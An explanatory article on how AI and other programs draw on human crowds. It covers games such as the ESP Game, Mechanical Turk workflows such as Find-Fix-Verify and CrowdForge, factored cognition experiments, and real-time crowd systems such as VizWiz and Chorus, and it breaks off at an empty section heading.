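# Human crowds as extra capacity for AI systems

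## What does it mean for a machine to draw on a crowd?

In human computation, a program hands some of its steps to people and uses their answers as it would use the output of a function. For example, a program that sorts holiday photographs might run entirely on a computer except when it must determine whether two pictures show the same beach. It then sends the pictures to a person, waits for a yes or no, and continues. The people who answer make up a crowd if there are many of them, they are mostly strangers to one another, and they come to the work through an open call or an online platform.

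When a machine draws on a crowd, a program makes the request and people carry it out, reversing the usual roles. People did organized calculations long before electronic machines existed. "Computer" was once a job title, as Law and von Ahn recount in *Human Computation* (2011), a survey of the field. Three astronomers worked out the path of Halley's Comet in 1758, and a 1938 project to compute mathematical tables employed more than 450 people with no skill in mathematics. The leaders of such projects broke a formula into simple sums, gave each human computer a sheet of instructions and combined the results. Sometimes two people did the same sum separately and a third compared their answers. Present-day systems still use most of these methods, with software in place of the project leader.

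Law and von Ahn distinguish human computation by its explicit control. An algorithm, or a person following one, decides which operations to perform, who performs each one and how. Wikipedia draws on a crowd but has little of this control, since no procedure assigns the articles or determines when they are finished. Projects such as SETI@home, whose volunteers lend idle processors to the search for alien radio signals, fall outside the definition because the volunteers contribute no thinking. A company that routes questions from its software to a fixed staff is using human computation without a crowd.

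### Two strangers and a picture

The best-known early example is a game for labelling images. In 2003 no program could reliably identify what a picture on the web showed. Search engines inferred it from the surrounding text, and labelling by hand was tedious and expensive. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), von Ahn and Dabbish proposed making labelling enjoyable enough that people would do it for free.

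Their ESP Game pairs two players at random over the internet. The players are anonymous and cannot exchange messages. Both see the same image, and each types guesses at what the other is typing. Once both have entered the same word, even at different times, that word becomes a label for the image, and the players score points and move on to a new one. A round lasts two and a half minutes and holds up to fifteen images.

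Each player in the game tries to type the same word as a stranger. The picture is the only thing they share, so the easiest way to match is to type something about it, even though the rules don't require a description. Two people typing at random from the game's 73,000-word dictionary would match about once in 73,000 pairs of guesses, so when two players match on "purse" within seconds, the picture most likely shows a purse. The program can therefore accept the label without recognizing the purse itself and without anyone checking the answer afterwards.

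All of this depends on the players acting independently, and much of the design protects that. The server starts games only at thirty-second intervals, so that friends who log on together are unlikely to be paired, and it refuses to pair two players with the same internet address. If a large group agreed in public to type "a" for every image, the server could detect this from a sharp drop in the average time to agreement. It could then pair players with recorded moves from earlier games, where the trick would fail. An operator can also require several pairs to agree on a word before it counts, although von Ahn and Dabbish required only one pair.

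Without restrictions, players would settle on "man" or "picture" every time. Each accepted label therefore becomes a taboo word that later pairs may not type for that image, which pushes them towards more specific words. When pairs keep passing on an image, the system retires it.

In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Each pair of players averaged 3.89 labels a minute. At that rate, von Ahn and Dabbish calculated, 5,000 people playing continuously could put one label on each of the 425 million images then in Google's index within 31 days. To test the labels' quality, they asked fifteen people who had not played during the trial to describe twenty images in their own words. For every image, the three most common words they used were already among the game's labels. Fifteen others judged that 85% of the labels would be useful in describing the image to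 someone who could not see it, and that under 2% were unrelated to it. These tests were small and used images that already had more than five labels, but the results are clear enough to show that the game produced useful labels. Google later adopted the game to improve its image search.

The tests do not measure how much the labels add. A player who wants points types whatever a stranger is most likely to type, and players do tend to type colours, synonyms and generic words. Researchers later built a program that played from a statistical model of past labels, without using the image. Agreement is good evidence about the image only to the extent that it comes from the image rather than from a habit both players share.

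### Paying by the task

Few jobs can be turned into a fun game, but paying people works for many more. On a crowdsourcing platform, the person or organization that posts and pays for a job is called the requester. The requester breaks the job into microtasks, which are small enough that a person can do one in seconds or minutes without knowing what the whole job is. Workers choose tasks from a list and collect a fee for each, often a few cents. More recently, the requester may also be an AI agent, a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as web services and payment accounts. The platform also offers an application programming interface, a set of commands that lets a program post tasks and fetch the answers automatically.

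Amazon opened the best-known of these markets, Amazon Mechanical Turk, in November 2005 and ran it until September 2026, taking a commission. AWS's launch notice, *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005), presented it as the reversal described above, in which a program could call on one person or coordinate many. A requester set the fee for each task, the number of workers who should do it and the time allowed, and could require workers to pass a test first. The requester then approved or rejected the finished work, and a rejection counted against the worker's reputation.

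Programmers saw very little of this. A blog post from the week after the launch, *Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005), called the service "an API that invokes humans" and repeated Amazon's comparison with a remote procedure call, the usual way for a program to get a result from another computer. Law and von Ahn print a short program of this kind that writes recipes. It takes a list of ingredients and the name of a dish, then runs a loop in which one function returns the next step and another returns whether the recipe is complete, stopping when it is. Both functions look ordinary, but each posts a task to Mechanical Turk and waits for a worker to answer.

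Amazon's slogan for Mechanical Turk was "artificial artificial intelligence". *Pennies for Web Jobs* (2006), in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Luis Felipe Cabrera, an Amazon vice president, used the phrase before an audience of developers in March 2006. The service is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton that hid a human chess master in its cabinet. The slogan was accurate, since users of an application built on the service would see what looked like machine intelligence but was supplied by people.

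The joke had a commercial argument behind it. Cabrera and an Amazon colleague, Jeff Barr, wrote in ACM Queue in 2006 that companies often scrapped projects needing a large network of people because assembling and managing the network cost more than the finished work was worth. A standing market removes most of that fixed cost, so a developer can buy forty judgements this afternoon and none tomorrow.

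### Counting the calls to people

How much a program gains from being able to ask people depends on how one counts their work. Computer science already had most of the tools for analyzing this. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols one step at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. They often add an oracle, a black box that answers a certain kind of question in a single step, to see what the machine could do with it. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) put a person in the oracle's place to define the human-assisted Turing machine.

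The simplest version of the model, which Yampolskiy summarises in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, represents a person as a set of yes-or-no problems, each of which he or she can decide in constant time. More realistic versions also specify how the time a person needs changes as the question gets longer, how likely the answer is to be right, or how reward affects performance. It is important to count human and machine work separately, because a human answer takes seconds and costs money, while a machine step takes almost no time or money. Crouser, Franklin and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Theoretical Techniques for Measuring the Use of Human Effort*, therefore write the work a system requires as a pair, ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H is the number of questions that go to people and Φ_M is the machine's own computation, each as a function of the size of the input.

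In *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems*, Crouser, Ottley and Chang (2013) retell an example from Shahaf and Amir. A system has to label n samples, each with a numerical value x. The right label is 1 if x is above a threshold w, and 0 otherwise. The program does not know w, but a person can look at any sample and tell the right label. For 1,000 samples, three designs compare as follows.

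| Design | Questions to people | Machine work | Labels guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine sorts the samples and picks a threshold at random | 0 | about n log n steps | 2 |
| People label every sample | 1,000 | almost none | all |
| Machine sorts, people label chosen midpoints | 10 | about n log n steps | all |

In the midpoint design, the program sorts the samples by x and asks about the one in the middle. If the answer is 1, everything above it must also be 1, and if the answer is 0, everything below it must also be 0. Each answer settles half the list, and the program then asks about the middle of what remains. The number of questions grows as the logarithm of n, so a million samples would need about twenty.

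Effective capacity is what a system can accomplish per unit of time and money, including with help from the people it can call on. At five cents an answer, labelling all 1,000 samples by hand costs $50 and the midpoint design costs 50 cents, so the same people can accomplish a hundred times as much on the same budget.

Asking fewer questions can take longer and make each mistake more damaging. A thousand separate questions can go to a thousand people at once, while the ten midpoint questems must be asked one after another because each depends on the previous answer. With a slow crowd, the thousand questions may well be finished first. Crouser and colleagues also caution that real people, unlike an oracle, tire, get bored, make mistakes and sometimes need to ask something before they can answer. If each answer is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten midpoint answers are right is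 only about 60%, and a wrong answer to the first question can spoil up to half the labels, whereas a mistake spoils only one label when people label every sample. Law and von Ahn therefore treat elapsed time and money as separate measures from the number of questions, and they include in elapsed time the wait before any worker notices the task.

Drawing on a crowd is worthwhile only when some steps are easy for people but difficult or impossible for the machine. Crouser and colleagues point out that a person with enough paper and pencils could imitate any program, but it would take an exorbitant amount of time. The steps that are easier for people keep changing. In 2005, AWS used recognizing objects in photographs as an example of something children do better than the most powerful computers, but current AI models do it routinely.

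### Training data, answers and oversight

People do three quite different jobs for AI systems, and writers have used the phrase "human in the loop" for all of them.

Some crowds supply training data before the system runs. For a 2010 image recognition competition, the organisers provided 1.2 million example images in 1,000 categories, and several Mechanical Turk workers checked each image for a small fee. Once a model has learned from such examples, it can label new pictures without the workers.

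Other crowds supply answers or carry out actions while the system is running. VizWiz, an application for blind people, lets a user photograph something with a phone and returns a description from a person in near real time. If nobody is available, the user gets no description. The people add to the system's capacity only while they are there, and they have to be paid or persuaded to help with every request.

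An overseer is a person who reviews an AI system's decisions and has the authority to change or stop them, such as a loan officer who can overturn a program's refusal. An overseer may not increase the amount of work the system does, and often reduces it. A VizWiz worker adds to the work done but has no say in what the application does next.

The following discussion covers people who answer questions or act while a system runs, and compares them with people who oversee it. The task alone does not always show which role a person has. Yampolskiy mentions Cyphermint, a cheque-cashing system in which workers compare a snapshot of the customer with the photograph taken at enrolment. If a worker can only report whether the faces match, and the program's rules determine what happens next, the worker is answering a question, even though the task looks like supervision. To oversee the transaction,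 the worker would need the power to halt it for reasons other than a face mismatch.

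## How is a job divided among people who never meet?

Labelling photographs takes little planning because no label depends on another. Most work is harder to divide. If five strangers each shorten the same paragraph, somebody still has to choose between the five versions or combine them. To use a crowd for such work, a requester needs a workflow, which is a fixed order in which a program gives out tasks, checks the results and puts them together. The workflow replaces the conversations that colleagues in an office would have.

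### Shortening one paragraph

In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built an add-in for Microsoft Word that sends a writer's text to Mechanical Turk for editing. They started from the rule of thumb that about 30% of what workers returned on open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did as little as possible. One who was given an error-filled paragraph on *Of Mice and Men* to proofread inserted a single character and submitted it. Others did too much. One who only had to reword a phrase replaced one adjective with ten. Well-meaning workers also added mistakes, such as cutting the novel's title to *Of Mice* or calling it a movie.

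The researchers' answer was a workflow called Find-Fix-Verify. One of their test texts was a blog post about print publishers and the iPad, in which the publishers "are going to have to offer something different". The workflow shortens the post's paragraph as follows.

In the Find stage, ten workers read the paragraph and mark passages that could be shorter. The program keeps a passage if at least two workers marked it. If the same person chose and repaired a passage, a lazy worker would always take the easiest one and leave the rest of the paragraph unchanged. Finding the passages separately also lets the program identify which later edits are alternative repairs of the same words.

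In the Fix stage, five workers receive the paragraph with "are going to have to" highlighted. They can read all of it but can change only the highlighted words, so an over-eager worker can't rewrite the rest. One might offer "must" and another "will need to". They also say whether the passage could be cut entirely. If so, the program adds a blank to the list of rewrites. Asking five people makes it likely that at least one rewrite will be good. If each rewrite has a 30% chance of being bad, and the failures are independent, all five will be bad only about once in 400 passages.

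The Verify stage guards against new errors. Five more workers see the rewrites with the changes marked, and each picks out at least one with a language problem and at least one that alters the meaning. The program removes the rewrites that a majority picks out. It bars Fix-stage workers from this stage, so nobody can vote on their own rewrite. The writer then sets the desired length with a slider, and the program looks for the longest combination of remaining rewrites that fits.

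In one pass, the workflow shortened five texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length. An average paragraph cost $1.41, with 55 cents spent on finding about two passages, 48 cents on rewriting them and 38 cents on checking. The work itself took a median of 118 seconds summed over the three stages, but the median wait for workers to accept the tasks was 18.5 minutes. That median understates the delay, because each stage needs several workers. A paragraph took between 44 and 84 minutes from start to finish for four of the texts, and between two and eight hours for the fifth, which was dense technical writing.

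The checking was weaker than the design suggests. Bernstein and colleagues went through all 126 suggested rewrites and found 37 ungrammatical. The voters caught 19 of those but also threw out 15 good ones. The share of bad rewrites fell from 29% to about 20%, which still leaves a writer with plenty to check. Dividing the work also caused some errors. In the technical text, one worker cut a parenthesis while another, working on a different passage, cut the phrase that went with it, and neither could know what the other had done.

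Proofreading with the same three stages went better. Workers found 33 of 49 errors, against 15 for Word's grammar checker, and the workflow fixed 29 of the 33, even though 45% of the suggested corrections were ungrammatical. Voters had an easier job here because they needed to pick only one good correction from a list. For shortening, they had to reject every bad one so that the slider had many versions to work with. Allen, He and Gadiraju (2023) point out in *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* that a language model could take over any of the stages. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) is a guide to building chains of model calls on such patterns.

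### Building on the last version or starting afresh

Soylent's workers wrote their rewrites without seeing each other's. They could instead have passed the text along, each improving the last person's version, as editors of a Wikipedia article do. *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) compared the two arrangements on Mechanical Turk. Each worker in the iterative version saw what earlier workers had produced, while the same number of workers in the parallel version started from nothing. The instructions and pay were otherwise the same.

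| Task | Iterative | Parallel | What lay behind the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing 30 images, mean rating out of 10 | 7.9 | 7.4 | Iterative descriptions were longer |
| Naming six invented companies, mean rating out of 10 | 6.4 | 6.2 | Parallel work gave the best name for four of the six |
| Reading 12 blurred passages, words correct | 65% | 62% | The gap may be chance |

For the image descriptions, six workers wrote in turn, and after each new version five voters decided whether it beat the best one so far. These iterative descriptions were rated slightly higher than those written in parallel, and the difference was statistically significant. But they were also longer, averaging 336 characters against 241, and the difference in ratings disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Iteration still helps if the aim is a fuller description. People spent about the same time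 either way, but those who inherited a text could spend it adding details.

The result was different for company names, because a client needs only one. Each worker suggested five. The names improved as workers saw more examples, and those from the last worker in the chain averaged 6.7, clearly above the parallel average. But workers also tended to imitate the names they saw. When the first worker naming an online chat company used "chat" in all five suggestions, the next two did the same in all ten of theirs. At the corresponding points in the parallel version, three of the fifteen names used the word. Parallel names varied more in quality, so more were terrible and more were excellent. The parallel version produced the best name for four of the six companies, which is weak evidence from such a small sample, but the greater spread showed up across all the names.

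In the blurred passages, a bad early guess could mislead later workers. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house", and an early worker in the chain read it as an offer of help. Later workers based their guesses on that reading, and after sixteen of them only 30% of the words were right. Several workers who saw the passage without earlier guesses read nearly all of it correctly. Little and colleagues suggest running several short chains at once and continuing only the best one. Each step in a chain also has to wait for the one before it, as with the midpoint questions in the earlier labelling example, and these averages don't include that delay.

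### Letting workers draw up the plan

Both arrangements assume that the requester knows what the pieces are. A program can't list the sections of an article on New York City without knowing something about the city. CrowdForge, which Aniket Kittur and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built in 2011, has the crowd decide on the pieces as well as complete them. It borrows its structure from MapReduce, a method for spreading a large computation over many machines.

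First, in a partition task, one worker writes an outline with headings such as "History" and "Getting around". The program turns each heading into several map tasks, in which workers each supply one fact on the topic and a link to its source. Then, in a reduce task for each heading, another worker turns the facts into a paragraph, and the program joins the paragraphs. Separating fact collection from writing keeps each task small enough to be a microtask. The steps can also nest, so a section can have its own outline.

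The team produced five articles this way, at an average of 36 tasks and $3.26 each. Eight workers each wrote a whole article alone for $3.05. The crowd's articles were longer, at 658 words against 393, and readers rated them higher, at 4.01 out of 5 against 3.75. The Simple English Wikipedia entry scored 3.95. The trial was small, and the difference in ratings only just reached statistical significance. Still, splitting the work did no harm, even though none of the paragraph writers had seen the others' paragraphs.

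A second experiment divided up the job of comparing cars for a suburban family. One worker listed what the family should look for, another listed cars, and the program used the two lists as the rows and columns of a table. Other workers then filled the cells with facts and condensed them, for $3.70 in all. When the researchers offered a single worker more than that to make a similar table alone, nobody managed it at any price they tried.

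The outline is the weak point because everything later depends on it, and one of the five articles suffered from a bad one. To test a remedy, the team had twenty workers outline a different topic, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, and twenty more each merge three of those outlines into one. In head-to-head comparisons, judges preferred the merged outline 61% of the time, and no merged outline was as unpopular as the worst of the originals. The extra spending on outlines therefore seems worthwhile.

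### Judging an argument one step at a time

A Soylent worker could read the whole paragraph, but in factored cognition each person sees only a small piece of the problem. The idea is that people might still be able to solve hard problems this way. For instance, a programming problem that would take one person five hours might go to thirty people who get ten minutes each. This matters for AI because some proposals for checking advanced systems depend on breaking a long argument into steps that an ordinary person can judge.

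Ought (2020), a research organization, tested a version of this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using smaller claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges never saw the full review. One judge might see the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimate how likely the main claim was if the smaller ones were true. Another might see one smaller claim with its quotations. The program accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

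Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When the full two-level case was divided among them, the best scoring rule gave the right verdict on 69% of 49 claims, but Ought chose that rule after seeing the data. The rule accepted 11 claims, one of them false, and rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. At least four people judged each step, and they disagreed so much that the result depended on how the program combined their estimates, with two other settings giving 59% and 55%.

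In one case, judges accepted the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered through it, and no quotation of the permitted length could correct the impression. In eight of the nine cases where judges in a typical setting accepted a false claim, they had overlooked that necessary evidence was missing.

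This helps to explain why the New York articles were coherent. A paragraph on the city's history can be good whatever the paragraph on transport contains, while the tone of a review depends on the whole text. Ought expected larger arguments with simpler steps to do better, but the best accuracy was 65% with one level and 69% with two, too small a difference to tell whether the extra level had helped.

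### Why adding people eventually slows a job

Even when a job splits cleanly, each extra person brings some work as well as taking some away. Somebody or some program has to hand out another piece, check it and fit it in with the rest. Suppose that a job contains 600 minutes of work that people can share equally and 20 minutes that they can't share, such as writing the instructions. Suppose also that each person adds half a minute of coordination. With n people, the job takes

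T(n) = 20 + 600/n + 0.5n minutes.

| People | Unshared work | Each person's share | Coordination | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 600 | 0.5 | 620.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 5 | 85 |
| 35 | 20 | about 17 | 17.5 | about 55 |
| 100 | 20 | 6 | 50 | 76 |

The first few helpers save hours. With n people already at work, one more saves roughly 600/n² minutes but adds half a minute of coordination, so adding people stops helping at about 35, when n² reaches 1,200. Beyond that the job gets slower, and with 100 people most of the time goes to coordination.

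These numbers are invented, so 35 has no special significance, but the example shows what a better workflow would change. If software cut the coordination to three seconds a person, the best size would rise to about 110 people and the time would fall to 31 minutes. The job would still take at least 20 minutes with any number of people, because that part of the work can't be shared. If everyone had to talk to everyone else, coordination would grow much faster than the formula assumes, since 10 people make 45 pairs and 100 people make 4,950. Workflows that keep workers apart avoid this extra coordination.

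In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), Mao, Mason and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers into 47 teams of 1 to 32 people. Each team had an hour to map the damage reported in 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines. Team members could see each other's entries and chat, but the researchers gave them no advice on how to organize. Each person's pay depended on both the team's result and their own time spent working.

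Larger teams made better maps, all the way up to teams of 32, although the setting seemed ideal for Brooks' law, the software engineering maxim that adding people to a late project makes it later. Many workers in the larger teams did complain that there were too many people to coordinate. The gains appeared to shrink as teams grew, but the data were too noisy to confirm this. People in the largest teams each put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, and they shifted from the harder task of classifying damage to the easier one of discarding irrelevant tweets.

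To find out whether working together was worth that loss, Mao and colleagues pooled the maps of people who had worked alone, as if they were a team. With few people, the pooled maps were generally better than the real teams' maps. But the pooled maps stopped improving at about eight hours of combined work and then got worse. More people found more of the damage, but they also reported the same events twice or in the wrong place, and nobody corrected these errors. Real teams of 16 or more averaged 0.54 on a score that combined completeness and accuracy, where 1 is a perfect map. Pooled groups of similar size averaged 0.35.

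The experiment doesn't test the formula directly, because it fixed the time and measured quality, while the formula fixes the job and calculates the time. It also stopped at 32 people, with only four teams of that size, so the downturn may appear only in larger teams. An abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Is bigger better?* reports that online groups with text chat and shared editing did best at between 25 and 35 people, on a set of tasks chosen to predict performance on many others. Mao and colleagues do establish that keeping people apart has its own disadvantage. Unless a workflow includes a step for reconciling answers, a large crowd of separate workers can produce a worse result than a smaller one.

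### When the plan has to change

A workflow can include a step only if its designer foresaw the need for it. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) studied how much complex work has to adapt as it goes along. According to Allen and colleagues' summary, they found that existing crowdsourcing methods could not provide that adaptation.

Workflows can adapt, but only to the kinds of surprises their designer has thought of. CrowdForge didn't need to know in advance how many sections an article would have, and a designer can add a branch for another case. But a CrowdForge worker who discovered while collecting facts that the outline was wrong had no way to say so. This limit matters for jobs like designing a new product, where much of the work is finding out what needs to be done.

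Better workers alone don't solve this problem. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues replaced anonymous microtask workers with paid experts, such as designers and engineers, who passed work to one another through a sequence of linked tasks. This approach could handle far more complex projects than microtasks could. But when several of the same researchers tried it on open-ended goals, the teams kept failing because nobody could fully break those goals into tasks beforehand.

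In 2017 the group proposed an alternative to a fixed sequence of steps. In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues gave each person a role and a place in a hierarchy, as on a film crew. Crew members may never have met, but a boom operator knows what to expect from a grip because both know what the jobs involve. If it rains, the crew can shoot a different scene without a written procedure for rain.

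The system, called Foundry, works through the online labour market Upwork. A leader creates a role, such as user interface designer, and lists the skills it needs. Foundry notifies suitable workers and puts those who respond in a queue. It then briefs the person who gets the job on the project and on the tasks that come before and after theirs. Finished work goes to the person one level up, who accepts it or sends it back with comments.

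Changes to the plan follow a procedure that programmers use for shared code. Any worker can copy the current plan and edit the copy, for example by adding a task, extending a deadline, creating a new role or moving a team. The worker submits the edited copy to people higher up, and the real plan changes only if they approve. This lets many people propose changes at once without the project changing direction with every proposal.

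Three flash organizations used Foundry on projects in product design, software development and game production. They set up new teams when plans changed, and workers suggested changes to both the work and the organization. When the market had no experts in medical privacy policy, one organization trained its own. These three projects show that a hired crowd can do this kind of work, but not how often it would succeed or how it would compare with an ordinary firm.

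Flexibility brings back work that a fixed workflow avoids. Someone has to negotiate contracts with the experts, brief newcomers and read every proposed change, which adds to the coordination time for each person in the formula above. That extra time seems hard to justify for shortening a paragraph, where the same three stages work every time. A flexible arrangement also needs a leader who understands the whole project. People filled that role in these trials, and AI agents have since begun to take it on.

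## How quickly can a crowd respond?

A program that needs a person's answer has to wait for somebody to notice the request. In Soylent, this wait was far longer than the editing. Most of the delay came from how workers found tasks on Mechanical Turk. They searched a long list, and a small new task soon dropped off the first page as other requesters posted theirs. A worker who spotted it still had to open it, accept it and learn what to do.

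Offering more places in a task seems to bring in the first worker sooner. Huang and Bigham (2017) tested a recruiting system on Mechanical Turk in *A 10-Month-Long Deployment Study of On-Demand Recruiting for Low-Latency Crowdsourcing*. The first worker was ready within 80 seconds 79% of the time when the system offered about eight places, but within two minutes only 40% of the time when it offered about five. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the system offered fewer places when it had already called in workers from a waiting pool, who could then no longer respond to the task posting.

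Between 2010 and 2018, researchers cut the wait for a crowd's response to seconds. Language models now answer most of the requests those systems were built for just as fast, so the systems are largely obsolete, but any service that needs a live person at short notice still faces the same problem.

### Questions from blind users

VizWiz, the photograph service for blind people, was one of the first attempts to get quick answers from a crowd. The user took a picture with an iPhone, spoke a question about it and heard the answers that Mechanical Turk workers typed. *VizWiz* (2010), by Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, describes quikTurkit, the program that found the workers.

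The phone contacted the server as soon as the user opened the application, which gave quikTurkit an average of 78 seconds to recruit workers before the question arrived. It posted up to 64 times as many tasks as it needed, because workers would take only a fraction of them in the first few minutes. It also varied the titles and prices so that the tasks filled more of the first page of search results. Workers who came early answered old questions until the new one arrived and went to the front of the queue.

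Eleven blind people tried VizWiz for a week and asked 82 questions. The first answer took 133 seconds on average, and each question cost 7 cents for about three answers. Many photographs were too dark or blurry to show what the user wanted to know, and questions about them took longer to answer. The first answer was right for 71 of the 82 questions, counting accurate explanations of why a photograph was unusable.

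To save time, VizWiz passed on each answer as it arrived and left the user to judge it. One person asked what temperature an oven was set to. After 69 seconds, a worker replied that it looked like 425 degrees but was hard to see. The next two answers were 400 and 450.

In a second trial, quikTurkit was set to keep eight workers busy all day, whether or not anyone had a question. Three users asked 15 questions and received a correct answer in 27 seconds on average. The pool cost $4.67 an hour, which comes to about $112 for the day, or $7.50 a question, roughly a hundred times the cost in the first trial. The cost per question was high mainly because there were so few users. With enough users, the same pool could have produced about 700 answers an hour at less than a cent each.

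### Paying people to wait

The retainer method pays workers a small fee to be on call, instead of paying them to answer old questions again. A worker accepts the job in advance, reads the instructions and leaves a browser tab open while doing other work. When a request arrives, the page shows an alert and plays a chime. In *Crowds in Two Seconds*, Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) paid workers between half a cent and one cent per minute of waiting, or 30 to 60 cents an hour.

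In one test of how long people would stay alert, 280 workers waited for an unknown time and then picked out the verbs in a paragraph. With waits of up to five minutes, about half the workers returned within two seconds of the alert and about three-quarters within three. With waits of up to thirty minutes, the median worker took more than ten seconds to return, and about half never completed the task. With waits of up to ten minutes, a 3-cent bonus for returning within two seconds raised the share who did so from 25% to 61%.

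Recruiting workers quickly helps little if their task then takes a minute. The same team built a phone camera called Adrenaline, which recorded a ten-second video and had waiting workers find the best still picture in it. Each worker moved a slider along the video without seeing the others' sliders. Once a third of them had stayed within the same quarter of the video for two seconds, the program narrowed the search to that quarter. After three or four rounds, one frame remained.

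This took a median of 11.6 seconds and cost 22 cents. When workers instead chose frames separately and a second group voted on them, it took 41.9 seconds and cost 53 cents. The people who shot the videos rated the pictures chosen by vote higher, at 6.6 out of 9 against 5.8, but their ratings varied too much for the difference to be certain.

### How many people should be waiting?

A larger pool of workers costs more, but a smaller one is more likely to be empty when a request arrives. *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (Bernstein, Karger and colleagues, 2012) analysed this trade-off using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

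Suppose that a pool has c places for waiting workers and that requests arrive at an average rate λ. Each request takes one worker out of the pool, and the program immediately starts looking for a replacement. Each empty place fills at an average rate μ, so finding a replacement takes 1/μ on average. The load, ρ = λ/μ, is the average number of requests that arrive in that time. The chance that a request finds every place empty is

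π(c) = (ρ^c / c!) / (1 + ρ + ρ²/2! + … + ρ^c/c!).

This is the Erlang loss formula, which also gives the probability that a caller finds all the lines of a telephone exchange busy. An empty place in the pool corresponds to a busy line, because a request makes the place unavailable until a new worker fills it.

For example, if a replacement takes six seconds and a request arrives every three seconds, the load is 2. With five places, the top of the fraction is 2⁵/5!, or about 0.267, and the bottom is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1.333 + 0.667 + 0.267, or about 7.267. The result is 3.7%, so about one request in 27 arrives when nobody is free and waits while the program recruits someone.

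The requester pays only for filled places, and the average number of these is c − ρ(1 − π(c)). For a load of 2 and pay of half a cent a minute, pools of different sizes compare as follows.

| Places | Chance that nobody is free | Workers waiting on average | Cost of waiting per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 | $0.24 |
| 3 | 21% | 1.4 | $0.43 |
| 5 | 3.7% | 3.1 | $0.92 |
| 8 | 0.09% | 6.0 | $1.80 |

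Services can miss fewer requests by sharing a pool of workers. Two services that each have a load of 2 and five places of their own will each miss 3.7% of requests. If they combine their ten places, the total load is 4 and they miss only about 0.5%, at a slightly lower cost. Sharing helps because one service is often quiet when the other is busy. Bernstein and colleagues therefore proposed that platforms run one large pool for all their requesters.

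Real pools do worse than the formula predicts. Between 10% and 20% of workers on retainer never responded to the alert, so a program needs to call a second worker whenever the first is slow. The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, although Bernstein and colleagues write that it holds for any pattern of arrivals. Only the time a replacement takes can follow any pattern. If requests come in bursts, the pool will usually be empty more often than the formula predicts.

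A program can avoid even the two-second wait for workers to return if it predicts a request and calls them early. In a test, fifty workers each answered an alert, watched a loading screen for up to twenty seconds and then had to click on a cartoon mole. They started moving the mouse a median of half a second after the mole appeared. Without the early call, the delay from alert to movement was 1.36 seconds. A game probably holds people's attention better than most paid tasks would.

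### A conversation with several people at once

A conversation is harder to staff than a single question because the workers have to stay for it, agree on what to say and know what has already been said. Chorus was a chat assistant that seemed to the user like one conversation partner, although a changing group of workers wrote the replies. In *Chorus* (2013), Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues give the example of an invented user who needs a present for a five-year-old boy. The version that opened to the public in May 2016 would have handled the request like this.

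When the user sends a first message, Chorus posts a task with ten places on Mechanical Turk and automatically replies that the chat will begin in a few minutes. New workers complete a short tutorial and join a page that shows the conversation. One worker proposes a Furby, an electronic toy. Others have read that it doesn't suit five-year-olds, and they suggest alternatives. All the workers can see the proposals and vote for them. Chorus sends any message that at least 40% of the workers present vote for, so two votes are enough when there are five workers.

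Workers vote on each other's messages, and the user sees only the ones that win. A worker who joins late can read the earlier messages and a "fact board", where the group keeps notes on what matters. In a previous conversation, a worker noted that this user usually spends about twenty dollars, so expensive suggestions get few votes. The group settles on an action figure at that price. While checking the route to the shop, one worker learns of a road accident and proposes a different shop, and the others vote for that message instead.

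Workers earned points, and later a bonus, for proposing, voting, adding facts and waiting. In a laboratory study of the earlier version, tasks took an average of 44.6 seconds with several workers and 103.4 seconds with one, because several people could search in parallel.

*Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) reports that 59 people held 320 conversations in the first month of public use. After the first week, the average wait for a worker's first reply was 72 seconds, far longer than a retainer would allow. The team decided against a full retainer because keeping ten workers on call around the clock would have cost $115 a day even with no conversations. Instead, when a conversation finished, any places still open became a temporary waiting pool. Each conversation cost $5.05 including bonuses, for a total of about $52 a day.

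Ending a conversation was awkward. Workers needed to know when their task was over, so they kept asking whether the user wanted anything else. Some users stopped replying, and one came back after 40 minutes to say thanks, which started a new session with new workers.

Voting filtered out most bad replies, but Chorus sent messages without a vote when only one or two workers had arrived. One worker sent a link to a comedy clip to a user who wanted to back up a database, and another falsely told a user that Chorus had to verify their real name. The fact board had no voting, and someone filled it with the letter "a" fifty times. One user sent workers threats and hate speech, apparently believing that Chorus was a machine, and apologized after learning that people were reading the messages.

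The workers also struggled to sound like one person. They told one user that Chorus was in the United Kingdom and another that it was in Florida. When somebody asked whether the Bible was God's word, the replies included one from a believer and one from an atheist. Voting can't give a group a single set of opinions, even though it can pick out a good answer to a factual question.

### Handing parts of Chorus to software

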